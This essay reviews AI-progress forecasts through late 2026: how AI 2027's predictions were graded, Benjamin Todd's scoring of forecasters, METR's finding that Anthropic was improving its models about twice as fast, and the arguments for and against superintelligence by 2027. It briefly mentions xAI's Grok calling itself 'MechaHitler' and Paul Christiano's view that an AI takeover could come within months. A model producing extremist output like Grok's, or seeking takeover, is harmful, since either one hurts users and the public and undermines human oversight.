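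The 70–90% range was based on a slightly different set of predictions than the 65% figure. The team had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It also left out the computing budget of the largest Chinese company for lack of data. These decisions are defensible, but if progress had been slow on the dropped predictions, removing them raised the measured pace. An author who retires a prediction should publish the result with and without it.

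A revised starting point can also change a grade. AI's effect on software research looked far behind schedule partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the effect at the scenario's start. The team also wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey to measure public salience. It may have, but forecasters are much more likely to question their choice of measure when a prediction turns out wrong.

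Verbal predictions leave even more room for interpretation. *AI 2027* expected no more AI incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and users had provoked some of this behaviour. Lifland and Kokotajlo called it a potential counterexample but didn't decide whether it counted. A commenter on the grading pointed out that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about whether an AI is aligned until something goes wrong.

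An outside grader removes some of these problems. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post by a reader of the scenario, found that everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about a month behind. A month's delay over the first five months is a pace of 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, which is closer to the scenario's pace than 65% but would still make superintelligence nearly seven months late.

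Some measures also stop working. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that Claude Opus 4.6, which had impressed Kokotajlo, had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's tests, so METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on the model's time horizon. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been real or a statistical artefact.

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, gave nearly the same answer. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen what a simplified uplift model implied. The agreement would be more convincing if a different person had set the inputs for each method.

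### Almost everyone was too slow

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 scoring covered superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself. Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, which Todd joined in August 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
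| Time horizon at 80% success | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by the end of 2027. The median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054, but AI did it less than two years after the survey.

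Todd attributes his errors partly to placing his forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Todd chose what to score, and the company leaders didn't answer a common set of questions. Most of the results also reflect one surprise, that AI's abilities grew quickly. Forecasters were mostly right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

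Still, the results undermine the common argument that a forum's dates should be discounted because its members have talked each other into expecting AI too soon. People usually turn to superforecasters to correct for this, but superforecasters underestimated progress most, as they had in the 2022 tournament. *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts Todd looked at. It was somewhat too fast overall but too slow on revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. People who share an outlook will probably make the same mistakes, but we can't infer from the shared outlook whether their dates are too early or too late.

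### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026 many people revised their dates within days of each other, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

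The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

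Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR takes no payment for such work, but Anthropic had invited it in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

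Anthropic's own account had been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

### From twice as fast to 2027

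Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, explained why a doubling matters so much. The argument in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes roughly as follows:

1. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
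2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each. With experimental compute on its old trend, researchers must therefore work 2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times as fast.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes a larger and larger speedup, perhaps tenfold by now.
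4. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. A simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's staff had reported a similar figure in informal polls, about 12 times.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%. AI's contribution to research had also been one of the scenario's weakest predictions in the August grading, which was done three months earlier and used a different measure.

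The team then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways. Extrapolating recent progress in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, extrapolating staff's self-reported speedup gave mid-2028, and keeping only the runs of the team's own model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. These methods rely on much the same information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

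Lifland's revision was especially large. In August he gave the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than SAR, a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2027, with a median of January 2030. If that implied a 15% chance of SAR by the end of 2027, and he now says 55%, his odds have risen from 0.18 to 1.22. He would then be treating the new evidence as about seven times likelier if SAR arrives by then than if it doesn't.

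Others also revised their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz put the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and thought most of these people should have revised their forecasts months earlier.

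### What the dissenters dispute

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026), he raises a problem with the second step of Cotra's argument. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more experimental compute, so Anthropic probably did. In Cotra's simple model, twice the usual experimental compute would cut the required researcher speedup from 9x to 4.5x.

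Tadepalli also doubts the staff's self-reports. In the model he uses, making researchers seven times faster is worth about as much as having 7² = 49 times as many of them. If so, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question like this, the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies a speedup of 1 ÷ √0.6, or about 1.3. The answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and it comes from a different company, but the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too large to ignore. It is also harder to exaggerate a trade-off than a speedup multiple, so other companies should ask the same question.

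The doubling might also have an older cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because companies began training reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Those models improved two to three times as fast as others. Anthropic released its first in February 2025, about 11 months into METR's 19-month baseline. If the pace of progress doubled then and stayed constant, the baseline would average (11 × 1 + 8 × 2) ÷ 19 = 1.4 times the original pace, and later progress would look about 1.4 times as fast as the baseline with no help from AI researchers. This could account for part of METR's figure of 1.9, but not all.

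The largest dispute is over what happens after AI automates AI research. Many people who forecast late dates think that AI will then need data from other fields, which it can't collect quickly. METR's evidence is about the automation itself, so it gives someone who held this view in October no reason to abandon it. Tadepalli finds the data bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm side. He also notes that Google DeepMind had caught up on public benchmarks, which is surprising if better internal models give a company a decisive lead.

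Naam (2026) argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that AI's feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but METR's report is evidence against that claim.

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, also disputes the loop. In a late-November discussion with Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively within three years on roughly fixed computing power and data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The two agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that society needs a plan either way.

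### Many forecasters, one source

The November revisions relied heavily on one report. Lifland and colleagues call it their biggest source. Cotra hadn't seen the redacted evidence. She thanked Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, for help or comments. Tadepalli's first explainer used Greenblatt's model and the same staff polls as Cotra. If five people each triple their odds after reading the same report, a reader who treats their revisions as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, when the report justifies only a factor of three.

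People published their reasoning, though, and Tadepalli reversed his position within weeks, so this was not an information cascade. Several forecasters also moved against their own earlier forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. The new evidence was therefore weaker than the reaction suggests, unless forecasters had good reason to trust METR's figure but not Anthropic's own.

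An interviewer could measure how much the shift in forecasts depends on METR's number by asking each forecaster for three dates: the one they held in October, the one they hold now, and the one they would hold if METR had reported 1.4. If the third date is close to the first for everyone, the whole shift comes from that number. The redacted evidence needs a second reader, such as another evaluator with the same access. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena it. A similar study at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be even better because it would use different data.

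The rival explanations also predict different things for 2027, which forecasters can write down now:

| If the main cause is | Then progress at Anthropic should |
|---|---|
| AI speeding up researchers | keep accelerating, even if experimental compute stays on trend |
| More experimental compute | speed up and slow down with spending on experiments |
| The switch to reasoning models | stay at about its present rate |

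Outsiders can't apply the first two tests unless Anthropic or METR publishes figures for experimental compute. They can check some other predictions without inside access. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
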